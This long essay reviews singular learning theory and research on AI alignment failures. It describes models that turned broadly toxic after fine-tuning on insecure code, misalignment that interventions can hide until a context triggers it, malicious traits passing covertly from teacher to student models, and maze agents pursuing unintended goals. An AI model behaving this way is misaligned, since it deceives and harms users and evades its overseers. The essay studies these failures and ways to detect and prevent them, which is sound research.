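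In an early experiment on a toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that training moved from solutions with a high loss and a low learning coefficient to ones with a lower loss and a higher coefficient. The free energy formula favors solutions in the same order as the amount of data increases.

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues moved on to small transformers and studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Liam Carroll, who worked on the paper, writes that this ability emerges in discrete stages, and that probing the geometry of the loss reveals the stages regardless of the model or data. Small language models first learn pairs of adjacent words, then longer phrases, and then how to continue repeated sequences, which they do with induction heads. The researchers could recognize these stages because they already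 knew what to look for. If a large model developed a new ability, the coefficient might change without revealing what the model had learned.

In 2025 Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on in-context linear regression, in which the prompt contains pairs of numbers from a hidden linear rule and the model must predict the next one. One solution works for new rules, and another memorizes the rules from training. The transformers first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated coefficient, and then moved to the memorizing one. *You Are What You Eat* takes this as evidence that gradient descent can behave over the course of training as the posterior does when the amount of data grows. The result is encouraging for the theory, although further training moved the network away from the solution that generalized better.

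### What susceptibilities measure

The coefficient is a single number, so two very different solutions can have the same one. Susceptibilities give more detail. A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would respond to a small change in its training data. Let $\phi$ be the property, averaged over sampled weight settings near the solution, and let $h$ be the share of new data mixed into the old. Then

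$$\langle\phi\rangle_h \approx \langle\phi\rangle_0 + h\chi,$$

where $\chi$ is the susceptibility. Suppose $\phi$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which starts at 0.90, and the susceptibility to a certain dataset is $-3$. Making that dataset 1 percent of the mixture should lower the refusal rate to 0.87. Researchers can estimate $\chi$ without retraining by checking how $\phi$ and the loss on the new data vary together across the samples.

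Hoogland distinguishes two uses. In the first, $\phi$ is the loss on another example, so the susceptibility estimates how much learning from one example affects performance on another. This is a Bayesian version of influence functions, a standard method of data attribution. When Hoogland's group applied it to ImageNet, related images, such as those of birds, snakes or aquatic mammals, ended up near one another, in agreement with the dataset's known hierarchy of categories.

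For the other use, $\phi$ is the average rise in the loss when the sampler varies only one component of the network, such as an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text). The results form a table with a row for each piece of text and a column for each component. A standard decomposition finds the main patterns in the table. In a small language model, the first pattern was nearly uniform and not very informative. The second separated the heads in the induction circuit from the rest and linked them to text that called for induction. Researchers can therefore connect part of a network with the data it handles before they have worked out the algorithm that part uses.

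The formula holds only for small changes. Deployment may bring large ones, such as the move from programs that a supervisor can check to programs that no one can. Hoogland suggests adding higher-order corrections and hopes that a second-order calculation will be enough, as it often is in physics. This has not yet been shown for the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

### From measurement to choosing data

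The Timaeus program treats data as central to alignment. Hoogland observes that training one architecture on different datasets can produce completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. Most alignment methods also work by changing the data.

If researchers knew how data shape a network's structure, they could try to work backward from the structure they want to the data that would produce it. Hoogland and Murfet call this patterning. Suppose that raising the share of code in the data by 1 percentage point would increase some measure of head A by 2 and of head B by 1, while the same increase in dialogue would increase only B, by 1. To raise A by 2 without changing B, a developer could add one point of code and remove one point of dialogue. The same approach applies to thousands of kinds of text and many components,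 though the algebra is harder.

*Patterning* (2026), by George Wang and Murfet, tested this in two settings. In a small language model, Wang and Murfet changed how much weight training gave to each kind of text, using the pattern of susceptibilities that picks out the induction circuit. The circuit formed earlier or later depending on the direction of the change. In the second setting, a network had to judge whether parentheses balance, which it could do with either of two algorithms. They could select which one the network learned by targeting the algorithms' local learning coefficients.

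The parenthesis experiment is the closest of these to what alignment researchers need, because it selects between different ways of doing a task. But Wang and Murfet knew both algorithms in advance. A developer who wants an honest model instead of a deceptive one doesn't have an example of each to measure, and may not know what distinguishes them internally. The method also assumes that gradient descent finds solutions the posterior favors. So far the researchers have changed the data only once, at the start of training, but they plan to develop a version that adjusts the data as training proceeds.

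Reinforcement learning would complicate the plan further. *You Are What You Eat* acknowledges that, to cover it, the program will need to build on statistics for data that aren't independent draws from a fixed source.

### How far the methods have reached in large models

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon and colleagues grouped pieces of text by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. The groups stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Ji and colleagues report that others have studied larger models. Urdshals and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and in 2026 Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied susceptibilities to a reward model with 9 billion. These are real language models, but the largest commercial systems are far bigger.

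Applying these measurements to a large model is easier than showing that the theory's interpretation of them is correct. Ji and colleagues tested the interpretation on Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. The model had to supply the correct closing bracket in nested sequences with four kinds of bracket. By the end of training, it ranked the correct bracket first among all possible next tokens about 60 percent of the time.

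The researchers first looked for the circuit responsible without using any geometry. They switched off the model's 144 components one at a time, traced the effects, and assigned 26 components to the circuit. The circuit keeps a record of which brackets are open. When they erased this record from the components that write it, accuracy on new sequences fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Erasing random information of the same size made little difference. They could then check whether the geometry identified the same components as important.

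At the end of training, ranking components by their estimated coefficients partly matched ranking them by the effect of switching them off. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On brackets in natural text, it fell to 0.16.

They also followed the components across 154 saved stages of training. The total curvature of the loss around a component tended to change when the component's effect did, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But correlating each component's curvature with the median effect of all components gave almost the same figure, 0.50, so much of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model.

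A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to the coefficient, was more specific to each component. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in the component's effect outside the circuit, but only 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the components inside the circuit grew more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained. This growth does not change the count, just as a loss of $100w^2$ and a loss of $w^2$ both have a coefficient of $1/2$. A safety team that watched only the coefficient could therefore miss a circuit becoming more influential.

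The test also raised doubts about the usual sampler. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the solution's immediate surroundings. When Ji and colleagues kept their samples where the predictions stayed nearly the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate. At one setting they report, the correction for flatter shapes such as $w^4$ was typically 0.03 percent of the estimate.

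Still, the wandering sampler's estimates rose and fell with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, an ability that none of the strictly local measures tracked. The sampler may be a good empirical tool even where the theorem behind it doesn't apply. The comparison covered one model on one artificial task, and others should repeat it before anyone relies on either result.

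### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse, who had worked on singular learning theory himself, explained in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) why he doubted its significance, especially for generalization. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and on the map from weights to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and a huge variety of maps, so Skalse argues that they can't explain why neural networks in particular generalize well.

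Skalse's example is a model that learns polynomials but encodes the coefficient of each power of $x$ as a product of several weights, with five weights for $x^4$. Many polynomials pass through the single data point $(1, 1)$, and Skalse claims that the theory favors $x^4$ over simpler ones because the weights can change in more ways without changing it. Murfet was not sure that the learning coefficients come out this way, but he agreed that someone could build a model with the property Skalse wanted. Counting free directions can mislead where valleys cross.

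The learning coefficient measures how hard it is to specify a function with a particular model's weights, which need not match how simple the function seems to people or how short a program for it would be on a general-purpose computer. Take a model with one weight, $v$, and let $f(x) = (1 + v^3)x^2$. At $v = 0$ this is $x^2$, and if $x^2$ is the right answer, the loss nearby rises as $v^6$, which gives a coefficient of $1/6$. At $v = -1$ the function is zero everywhere, and if zero is the right answer, the loss nearby rises as $(v+1)^2$, which gives $1/2$. A lower coefficient means a simpler function, so by this measure $x^2$ is simpler than a function that is always zero.

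Murfet replied by separating two puzzles. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. He thinks the theory comes close to solving this, apart from some technical gaps. The second is why neural networks do generalize on the kinds of data people care about, and he conceded that the theory is far from solving it. The theory reduces this second puzzle to the question of why networks have low coefficients on natural data. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some introductory posts had let readers believe the second puzzle was solved.

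In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the learning coefficient does depend on the map from weights to functions, as well as on the prior and the data. He is right about the definition, but Skalse's point still holds, because someone has to work out the coefficients for a given architecture and show that low ones correspond to the functions people want.

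Another commenter sketched how this might work, using an example in which a network with three units generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can switch off the spare unit or have two units do the same work, and either way some weights can vary without changing the output. A good solution therefore has a low coefficient relative to the size of the learner when a smaller network could have produced the data. Skalse replied that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. Everyone in this part of the exchange expected low coefficients to go with simplicity in real networks, but they disagreed about whether singular learning theory explains the connection or has to assume it.

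Skalse prefers to study the map directly. He thinks the bias toward simple functions in networks with random weights already explains why trained networks generalize. His account is also incomplete, as he acknowledges, because it doesn't identify the exact kind of simplicity each architecture favors. Predictions about honest and deceptive models would depend on knowing this.

He also objects that Watanabe's results describe a limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalization. Murfet considers it an empirical question whether the limit is useful. He reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with fairly small samples in the toy model of superposition, but said it was an open question whether it would also do so for large language models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, however, warns that with realistic amounts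 of data the errors could grow exponentially with the number of weights, and that the exact result requires perfectly flat directions.

Adding a small squared term to the loss $w^4$ shows why the amount of data matters. If the loss is $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$, the theoretical coefficient is $1/2$, because the squared term dominates close to zero. But the two terms are equal at $w = 0.01$, where the loss is only 0.00000002. At higher losses the function behaves as if its coefficient were $1/4$, and a learner would need tens of millions of examples to detect the difference. A researcher's measurement may therefore describe the network well at the scale that matters in practice and still differ from the number in the theorem.

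### Whether Bayesian results apply to gradient descent

Critics often object that developers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. Skalse does not think this is a serious problem, because experiments have found the two processes quite similar. Murfet, who has more invested in the theory, thinks the difference is larger. Hoogland acknowledges that the Bayesian learner is an idealized stand-in, and that researchers have to check its predictions on networks trained the usual way.

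The evidence is mixed. The regression experiment followed the order the theory suggests, but Pakman and colleagues found in experiments with random weights that networks trained by gradient descent generalized better than typical networks with a perfect fit. One commenter on Skalse's post thinks the distinction matters more than many people realize, citing networks trained on modular addition that sometimes memorize their examples even though a general solution exists.

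Grokking shows the difficulty. Once a network has memorized its training data, the memorizing solution and the general one fit about equally well, so the posterior should immediately favor the general one, which is simpler. But gradient descent can take thousands of further steps to reach it. The free energy formula ranks the two solutions but does not predict how long gradient descent will take to move from one to the other, or whether training will stop first. The timing can matter as much as the ranking to a developer who wants to know what a particular run will produce.

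Skalse still expected the theory to help with sudden changes during training, possibly including grokking and double descent. Murfet said at the time that he also saw its value there, more than in explaining generalization.

### Predicting or preventing safety failures

None of the experiments with induction circuits, brackets, parentheses or groups of text predicted or prevented a safety failure in a large model. AISI lists the central questions as open research problems, including whether local learning coefficients measured during training or fine-tuning can predict a sudden change in a model's honesty, and whether susceptibilities can show what change in the training data would bring out a particular behavior.

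The work that comes closest to a safety application is by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who used susceptibilities to reduce biases in the 9-billion-weight reward model. A reward model scores answers during training on human preferences, so a bias toward flattery, for example, can carry over to the model being trained. Reducing such biases addresses a practical source of bad behavior, but researchers have to know which bias they want to remove, and it is harder to warn developers about a failure that nobody has thought of.

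A convincing test of the theory would start with several models that perform equally well in training. Researchers would use the coefficients or susceptibilities to predict which models will behave badly on new kinds of prompts, and record the predictions before running those prompts. These predictions would also have to be more accurate than ones based on simpler measures such as the loss or the total curvature, since ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the local estimate in the bracket experiment.

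## What theory has explained about alignment failures in experiments

In recent years, experimenters have produced several alignment failures under controlled conditions. So far, deep learning theorists have mostly explained these failures afterward rather than predicting them, and few of their explanations have led to remedies.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding examples in which the assistant's answers contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

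According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The effect therefore depends on both the insecure code and the apparent reason for writing it.

No theory had led people to expect this. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says that Betley's group discovered the effect by accident. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed that the result was highly unexpected.

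Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in music. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect can result from training a single rank-1 adapter, a small addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table of weights, such an adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in the full table.

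A model could fit the bad medical advice by giving harmful answers only to medical questions or by giving harmful answers in general. Models learn the broad rule even though both fit the training data, so inductive bias must favor it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the two rules in 2026 and found that the broad one is the easier solution for the model. "Easier" could mean that the broad solution requires a smaller change to the weights, or that it holds up better when the weights are perturbed. The local learning coefficient from singular learning theory is related to the second meaning.

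Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on one narrow task with different learning schedules, hoping that some would lead to a better-behaved solution than the broad one. They found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions and had a similar or lower training loss. This fits the view that the broad solution is easier, but their schedules may have missed a better one.

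Li, Dai and colleagues found that researchers can measure part of the pattern before fine-tuning. They tested twelve combinations of six open models and four harmful datasets. For each, they averaged the original model's activations at one layer across the fine-tuning prompts. They also measured how far its activations were from that average on each of 822 chatbot prompts that someone could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

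Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. A perfect inverse relationship would be −1. This is roughly what the neural tangent kernel would suggest, because a training step should most affect inputs that are similar, to the model, to the training example.

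The correlation probably overstates how well the method would predict a single answer, because it comes from the best-performing layer in each setting and from scores averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts. The distance predicts which prompts a harmful dataset will affect most, but not whether a dataset such as insecure code will have this effect at all.

The results count against two popular explanations. One is that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets pushes a model in the same "misalignment direction" in its activations. In the model Olmo, Li, Dai and colleagues found that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The cosine between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The similarity seems to depend partly on format, since the medical and financial datasets both consist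 of requests for advice. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average even though the content stayed the same.

The other explanation is that the model adopts an evil persona. But when the researchers used a prompt to give a model such a persona, its answers didn't get more evil as prompts got closer to the training data.

These internal directions offer a partial remedy. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead made the medical model worse, so a developer would need to extract the right direction from a model that is already misaligned. Some researchers recommend mixing harmless data into the training set. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues warn in a 2026 paper that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, so a model might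 still misbehave when particular contexts trigger it.

Even basic measurements of misalignment need care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost immediately. Much of the apparent cure came from a difference in response length. After correcting for this, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

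### Subliminal learning

Developers often use distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. For example, when a language model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too.

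A misaligned teacher might pass on its misalignment in the same way, and removing objectionable content from the data may not prevent this. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can transfer through faithful paraphrases of the teacher's text, and even through text whose meaning contradicts the trait.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes a small step $d$ that strengthens a trait. Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's outputs on some unrelated inputs, and let $J$ be the derivative of these outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's step changes the outputs by approximately

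$$f(\theta_0 + d) - f(\theta_0) \approx Jd.$$

The student is still at $\theta_0$. It takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The slope of this loss is $-J^\top J d$, so with a learning rate of $\eta$ the student's step is

$$s = \eta J^\top J d.$$

The inner product of the two steps shows whether they point in similar directions:

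$$d \cdot s = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, |Jd|^2 \geq 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Now suppose the teacher's step was itself a step of gradient descent on some loss $L$ for the trait, so that $d = -\alpha \nabla L$. The student's step then changes that loss by approximately

$$\nabla L \cdot s = -\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\, |Jd|^2.$$

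To this approximation, imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs either moves the student toward the trait or has no effect on it.

For example, let a model with two weights and one output have gradient $J = (1, 2)$, and let the teacher's step be $d = (0.03, 0.01)$. The teacher's output rises by $0.03 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by $0.1 \times 0.05 \times (1, 2) = (0.005, 0.01)$. The two steps differ, but their inner product is positive (0.00025). If the teacher had moved by $(0.02, -0.01)$ instead, its output would not have changed and the student would not have moved.

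The argument assumes that both models start with the same or nearly the same weights. If they start with different weights, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the student's step could point toward the teacher's or away from it. The steps must also be small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold, and the student must use ordinary gradient descent. An adaptive optimizer scales the step separately for each weight, which can make the inner product negative. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect.

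Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the theorem covers only the student's first step. In their experiments, students learned more at first as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, then less as it moved further.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the mechanism also works over a full training run. Their teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that played no role in the task. The student learned to match those three outputs, training only on random noise. It then classified 55.28 percent of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

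At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the update that would match the teacher's extra outputs with the one that would improve digit recognition. The two updates were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly in the same direction on 78 percent of steps. When the researchers removed the part of the first update that would also improve digit recognition, digit accuracy fell to 10.14 percent, while the student still matched the extra outputs about as well. This is strong evidence that the mechanism in the theorem keeps operating after the first step, at least in this small network.

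*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to explain two further findings. Adding extra outputs transfers more of the teacher's skill because each one gives the student more information about the layer below. If that layer has 256 units, three extra outputs can reveal at most three independent combinations of the units' values for any one input. Random noise works better than real images because it activates a wider range of the network's features. The paper's experiments confirmed these explanations, but both findings were already known.

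A related calculation can estimate whether a hidden trait will transfer through a model's ordinary outputs. Zhang and Chen trained teacher networks to recognize digits and clothing but to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only the teachers' outputs for digits. They calculated how much of the weight change responsible for the confusion was visible in those outputs. The result was 0.11 for a small ordinary network, whose student confused the two items 41 percent as often as its teacher. For small convolutional networks, which are designed for images, both figures were approximately zero. For a simulated quantum network, they were 0.73 and 95 percent. The calculation ranked the networks correctly, but it covered only a few.

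The theory is less complete for language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes most of subliminal learning to the student learning a steering vector, a fixed change to its activations that shifts its behavior. In the paper's experiments, subliminal learning occurred only with low-rank training, which restricts how the weights can change, and adaptive optimizers made it easier. The theorem doesn't explain why low-rank training was necessary, and its guarantee doesn't cover adaptive optimizers. The paper also calls it a mystery why some traits transfer and others don't.

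The theorem suggests a simple precaution: using a student and teacher that don't come from the same original model. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits transferred between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. The precaution should therefore reduce the risk but not remove it.

Other remedies have had mixed success. Liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, had worked in small language models, but it only lowered digit accuracy from 55 to 49 percent in Kitkana and Arora's experiment. Removing the shared part of the update worked much better, but developers would have to know what the trait is to calculate that part. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares several datasets for the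 same task and can keep a trait from showing when only a minority of the datasets carry it. The method doesn't stop a student from learning the trait from any one dataset.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) is the clearest example of an explanation leading to a remedy. The researchers found that a biased teacher leaves small, measurable preferences in its data that repeatedly push the student toward the trait. They then designed a training method to limit this drift. It reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent, with little loss of accuracy on the student's main task.

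### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Researchers demonstrated it in simple games in 2022. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent ran to the right instead of collecting the coin.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether they could predict an agent's goals in new situations from its training history. Their agents were networks with 4.8 million weights that navigated 8-by-8 mazes. An agent gained 1 point for reaching an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on a single goal, and others trained on one goal and then a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

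The main comparison covered 12 agents trained in one stage and 96 trained in two. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs, some of which included a color or shapes that no agent had trained on. Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between such objects.

The preferences were nevertheless quite consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, with a larger difference between two scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs.

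Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did. The agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new goal's other feature.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young used a model with ten hidden numbers, $w$, instead of the network's millions of weights. An object's value to the agent is

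$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features and $S$ represents how noticeable each feature is and how easily the agent confuses it with others. Training on a goal raises its value until it reaches a fixed level, $1/\tau$. If training continues to that point, the hidden numbers become

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{|S^\top \phi|^2}\, S^\top \phi.$$

Suppose all features are equally noticeable, the agent never confuses them, and $1/\tau$ is 4. An agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross will give "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If it then trains on a black cross, "cross" already supplies 2 of the required 4, and training splits the remaining 2 equally between "black" and "cross".

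| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After both stages, a red cross is worth 5 and a black cross 4, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the red cross about 73 percent of the time, even though the second stage rewarded it for reaching a black one. If shape were twice as noticeable as color, the first stage alone would give "cross" a value of 3.2 and "red" a value of 0.8.

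Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 constants to a larger group of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. When they fitted the constants using only agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. It also did better than a version that used only the latest stage.

These results are relevant to the dispute over path dependence in deceptive alignment, because they show that an early goal can persist through later training. The order of the training stages had real effects, but it accounted for relatively little of the difference between agents. A version of the model that ignored the order did almost as well as the full one.

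The method comes closer to forecasting alignment failures than most of the work on language models. It is a model of the agents' behavior, partly inspired by theories of how animals learn. Brown and Young did not derive it from the equations for training a network. They tested one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one random seed per agent. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for more complicated goals. They have not yet shown that a developer could use the model to choose a training sequence that avoids an unwanted goal.

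### Formal guarantees against failure

Theory that doesn't explain how a particular failure arises could still be useful if it gave developers a reliable way to catch or prevent failures. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, lists mathematical limits on safety guarantees among the field's unsolved challenges. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer guarantees based on their population of requirements, each with its own threshold for acceptable loss.

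In addition to estimating the gap between training and the full population, they prove a guarantee for a simple acceptance test. A tester draws $n$ requirements at random, checks each with $k$ new test cases, and accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold for every requirement. Suppose the model violates more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all requirements by more than a margin $\gamma$. With enough test cases, each such violation has at least a 50 percent chance of being visible when the tester draws that requirement. The probability that the model passes the whole test is then at most

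$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^n \leq e^{-n\epsilon/2}.$$

To keep this probability at or below $\delta$, it is enough to use

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil \frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the tester needs 600 requirements with 35 test cases each, 21,000 in total. A model that seriously violates more than 1 percent of the requirements has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Lowering the tolerated fraction to one in a million would take about 6 million requirements and 210 million test cases. The test is therefore practical for detecting fairly common failures, but detecting extremely rare ones takes a very large number of test cases.

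Like the estimate of the gap, this guarantee holds only if losses lie between 0 and 1, the model is fixed, and the requirements are drawn from the right population. In an example of emergent misalignment, a model trained on insecure code gave toxic answers to other questions. If a developer tested that model only with coding requirements, the guarantee would not cover those answers.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a way to train a system to meet all its training requirements. In each round, a learning program trains a model on a weighted mixture of the requirements. The procedure then tests the model and increases the weight on the requirements it did worst on:

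$$q_i^{\text{new}} \propto q_i\, e^{\eta \hat{v}_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the weight on requirement $i$, $\hat{v}_i$ is the amount by which the measured loss exceeds the threshold, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The final system chooses at random among the models from all the rounds each time someone uses it.

This procedure also has a guarantee, but the guarantee requires stronger assumptions. One is that a single model could meet every requirement by some margin. Another is that, for every weighting, the learning program finds a model whose true average loss is close enough to the best possible. If the program always beats the weighted thresholds by at least 0.1, the theorem guarantees success on 1,000 training requirements with 95 percent confidence after about 31,700 rounds. Each round trains a model, so that many rounds would be impractical for large systems, although fewer might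 be enough in practice.

The guarantee also covers only the average behavior of the whole collection. An individual model in it could still violate a safety requirement, and the system would sometimes use that model. The theorem doesn't show that the system will meet requirements it wasn't trained on.

### Prediction, explanation and remedy

Brown and Young came closest to prediction in their maze experiments, where they predicted the preferences of agents whose data they had not used to fit the model. Predicting a new kind of failure would be harder, because researchers would first have to know what to measure.

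| Failure | Predicted in advance | Explained later | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | No. It surprised experts. | Partly. The broad solution seems easier to learn, but the reason remains contested. | Partial. Researchers can remove a model's own misalignment direction once they have found it. |
| Subliminal learning | No known prediction. | A theorem covers the first step from a shared start. The explanation for language models is less complete. | Limiting drift toward the trait cut malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent in one experiment. |
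| Goal misgeneralization | Partly. In mazes, agents with one stage of training helped predict the preferences of agents with two. | A simple model explains how early goals persist in the maze agents. | Moving the coin in a few training episodes fixed CoinRun. Brown and Young have not tested a remedy based on their model. |

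## How much of the needed work academic machine learning will do

Theorists have mostly explained alignment failures after experimenters found them. Academics may do better through their ordinary research. If so, someone who cares about alignment adds little by doing or funding the same work. But if academics don't study the questions that alignment depends on, those questions are neglected even if many people work on deep learning theory.

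### The growth of academic theory

Simon and colleagues report that the success of deep learning has drawn researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience into the field and made it much bigger. Eleven of their paper's fourteen authors list a university affiliation. Physicists hold regular events on the subject at established centers such as the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics and the Les Houches School of Physics. Simon and colleagues ask newcomers only for undergraduate mathematics, some familiarity with deep learning and a desire to learn, not for a particular degree.

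Several funders have set up programs for this kind of theory. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy, agreed to fund two large teams, one led by the University of California, Berkeley and the other by Johns Hopkins University. NSF described their task as finding the theoretical foundations of deep learning. In its call for proposals, NSF (2020) listed the interpretability and reliability of algorithms among the issues that made such a theory necessary. The same year, the US Office of Naval Research gave a seven-university team a grant to develop a rigorous theory (Rice University, *Researchers set sights on theory of deep learning*, 2020).

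The Simons Foundation has since launched a Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Its members treat AI as a complex physical system and study how data, architecture and training interact. It has 17 principal investigators across North America, Europe and Asia (Papageorgiou, 2025, *EPFL joins global Simons quest to unlock the science behind AI*). NSF also runs a broader competition, *Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence (MFAI)*, whose latest deadline is October 9, 2026.

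| Program | Start | Money |
|---|---|---|
| NSF and Simons Foundation, two teams | 2020 | $10 million per team over five years |
| Office of Naval Research | 2020 | $7.5 million over five years |
| Simons collaboration | September 2025 | Up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three more |
| NSF, mathematical foundations of AI | 2026 deadline | Up to $8.5 million a year, in three-year awards of $0.5–1.5 million |

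These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading AI model. The Simons collaboration's $2 million a year comes to about $118,000 for each principal investigator, including overheads. But the sums are large by the standards of alignment research. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The table also leaves out the salaries that universities pay theorists anyway.

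Some theorists now give safety as a reason for their work. Simon and colleagues list it alongside scientific curiosity and practical engineering, and they name AI safety researchers among those they hope to persuade. They think the singular learning theory community is pursuing the same goal with different tools. They expect a theory of training to resolve their ten main open questions within a decade. If they are right, and if a decade is soon enough, alignment researchers could leave much of the general theory to theorists like them.

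### Leech's estimate of what academics contribute

In 2020 Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academics were contributing to AI safety without necessarily aiming to. He compared them with researchers connected to the effective altruism movement, who worked at a few nonprofits, on the safety teams of AI companies, or independently. This second group was small. Leech counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and a thorough review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

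Most of those academics did nothing relevant to the long-term problem, so Leech estimated the share of their work that did count. Let $c$ be the share of academic AI research that aims at capabilities and $s$ the share that aims at short-term safety. Let $p$ be the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and $q$ the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety. The relevant share is then

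$$r = cpq + sq.$$

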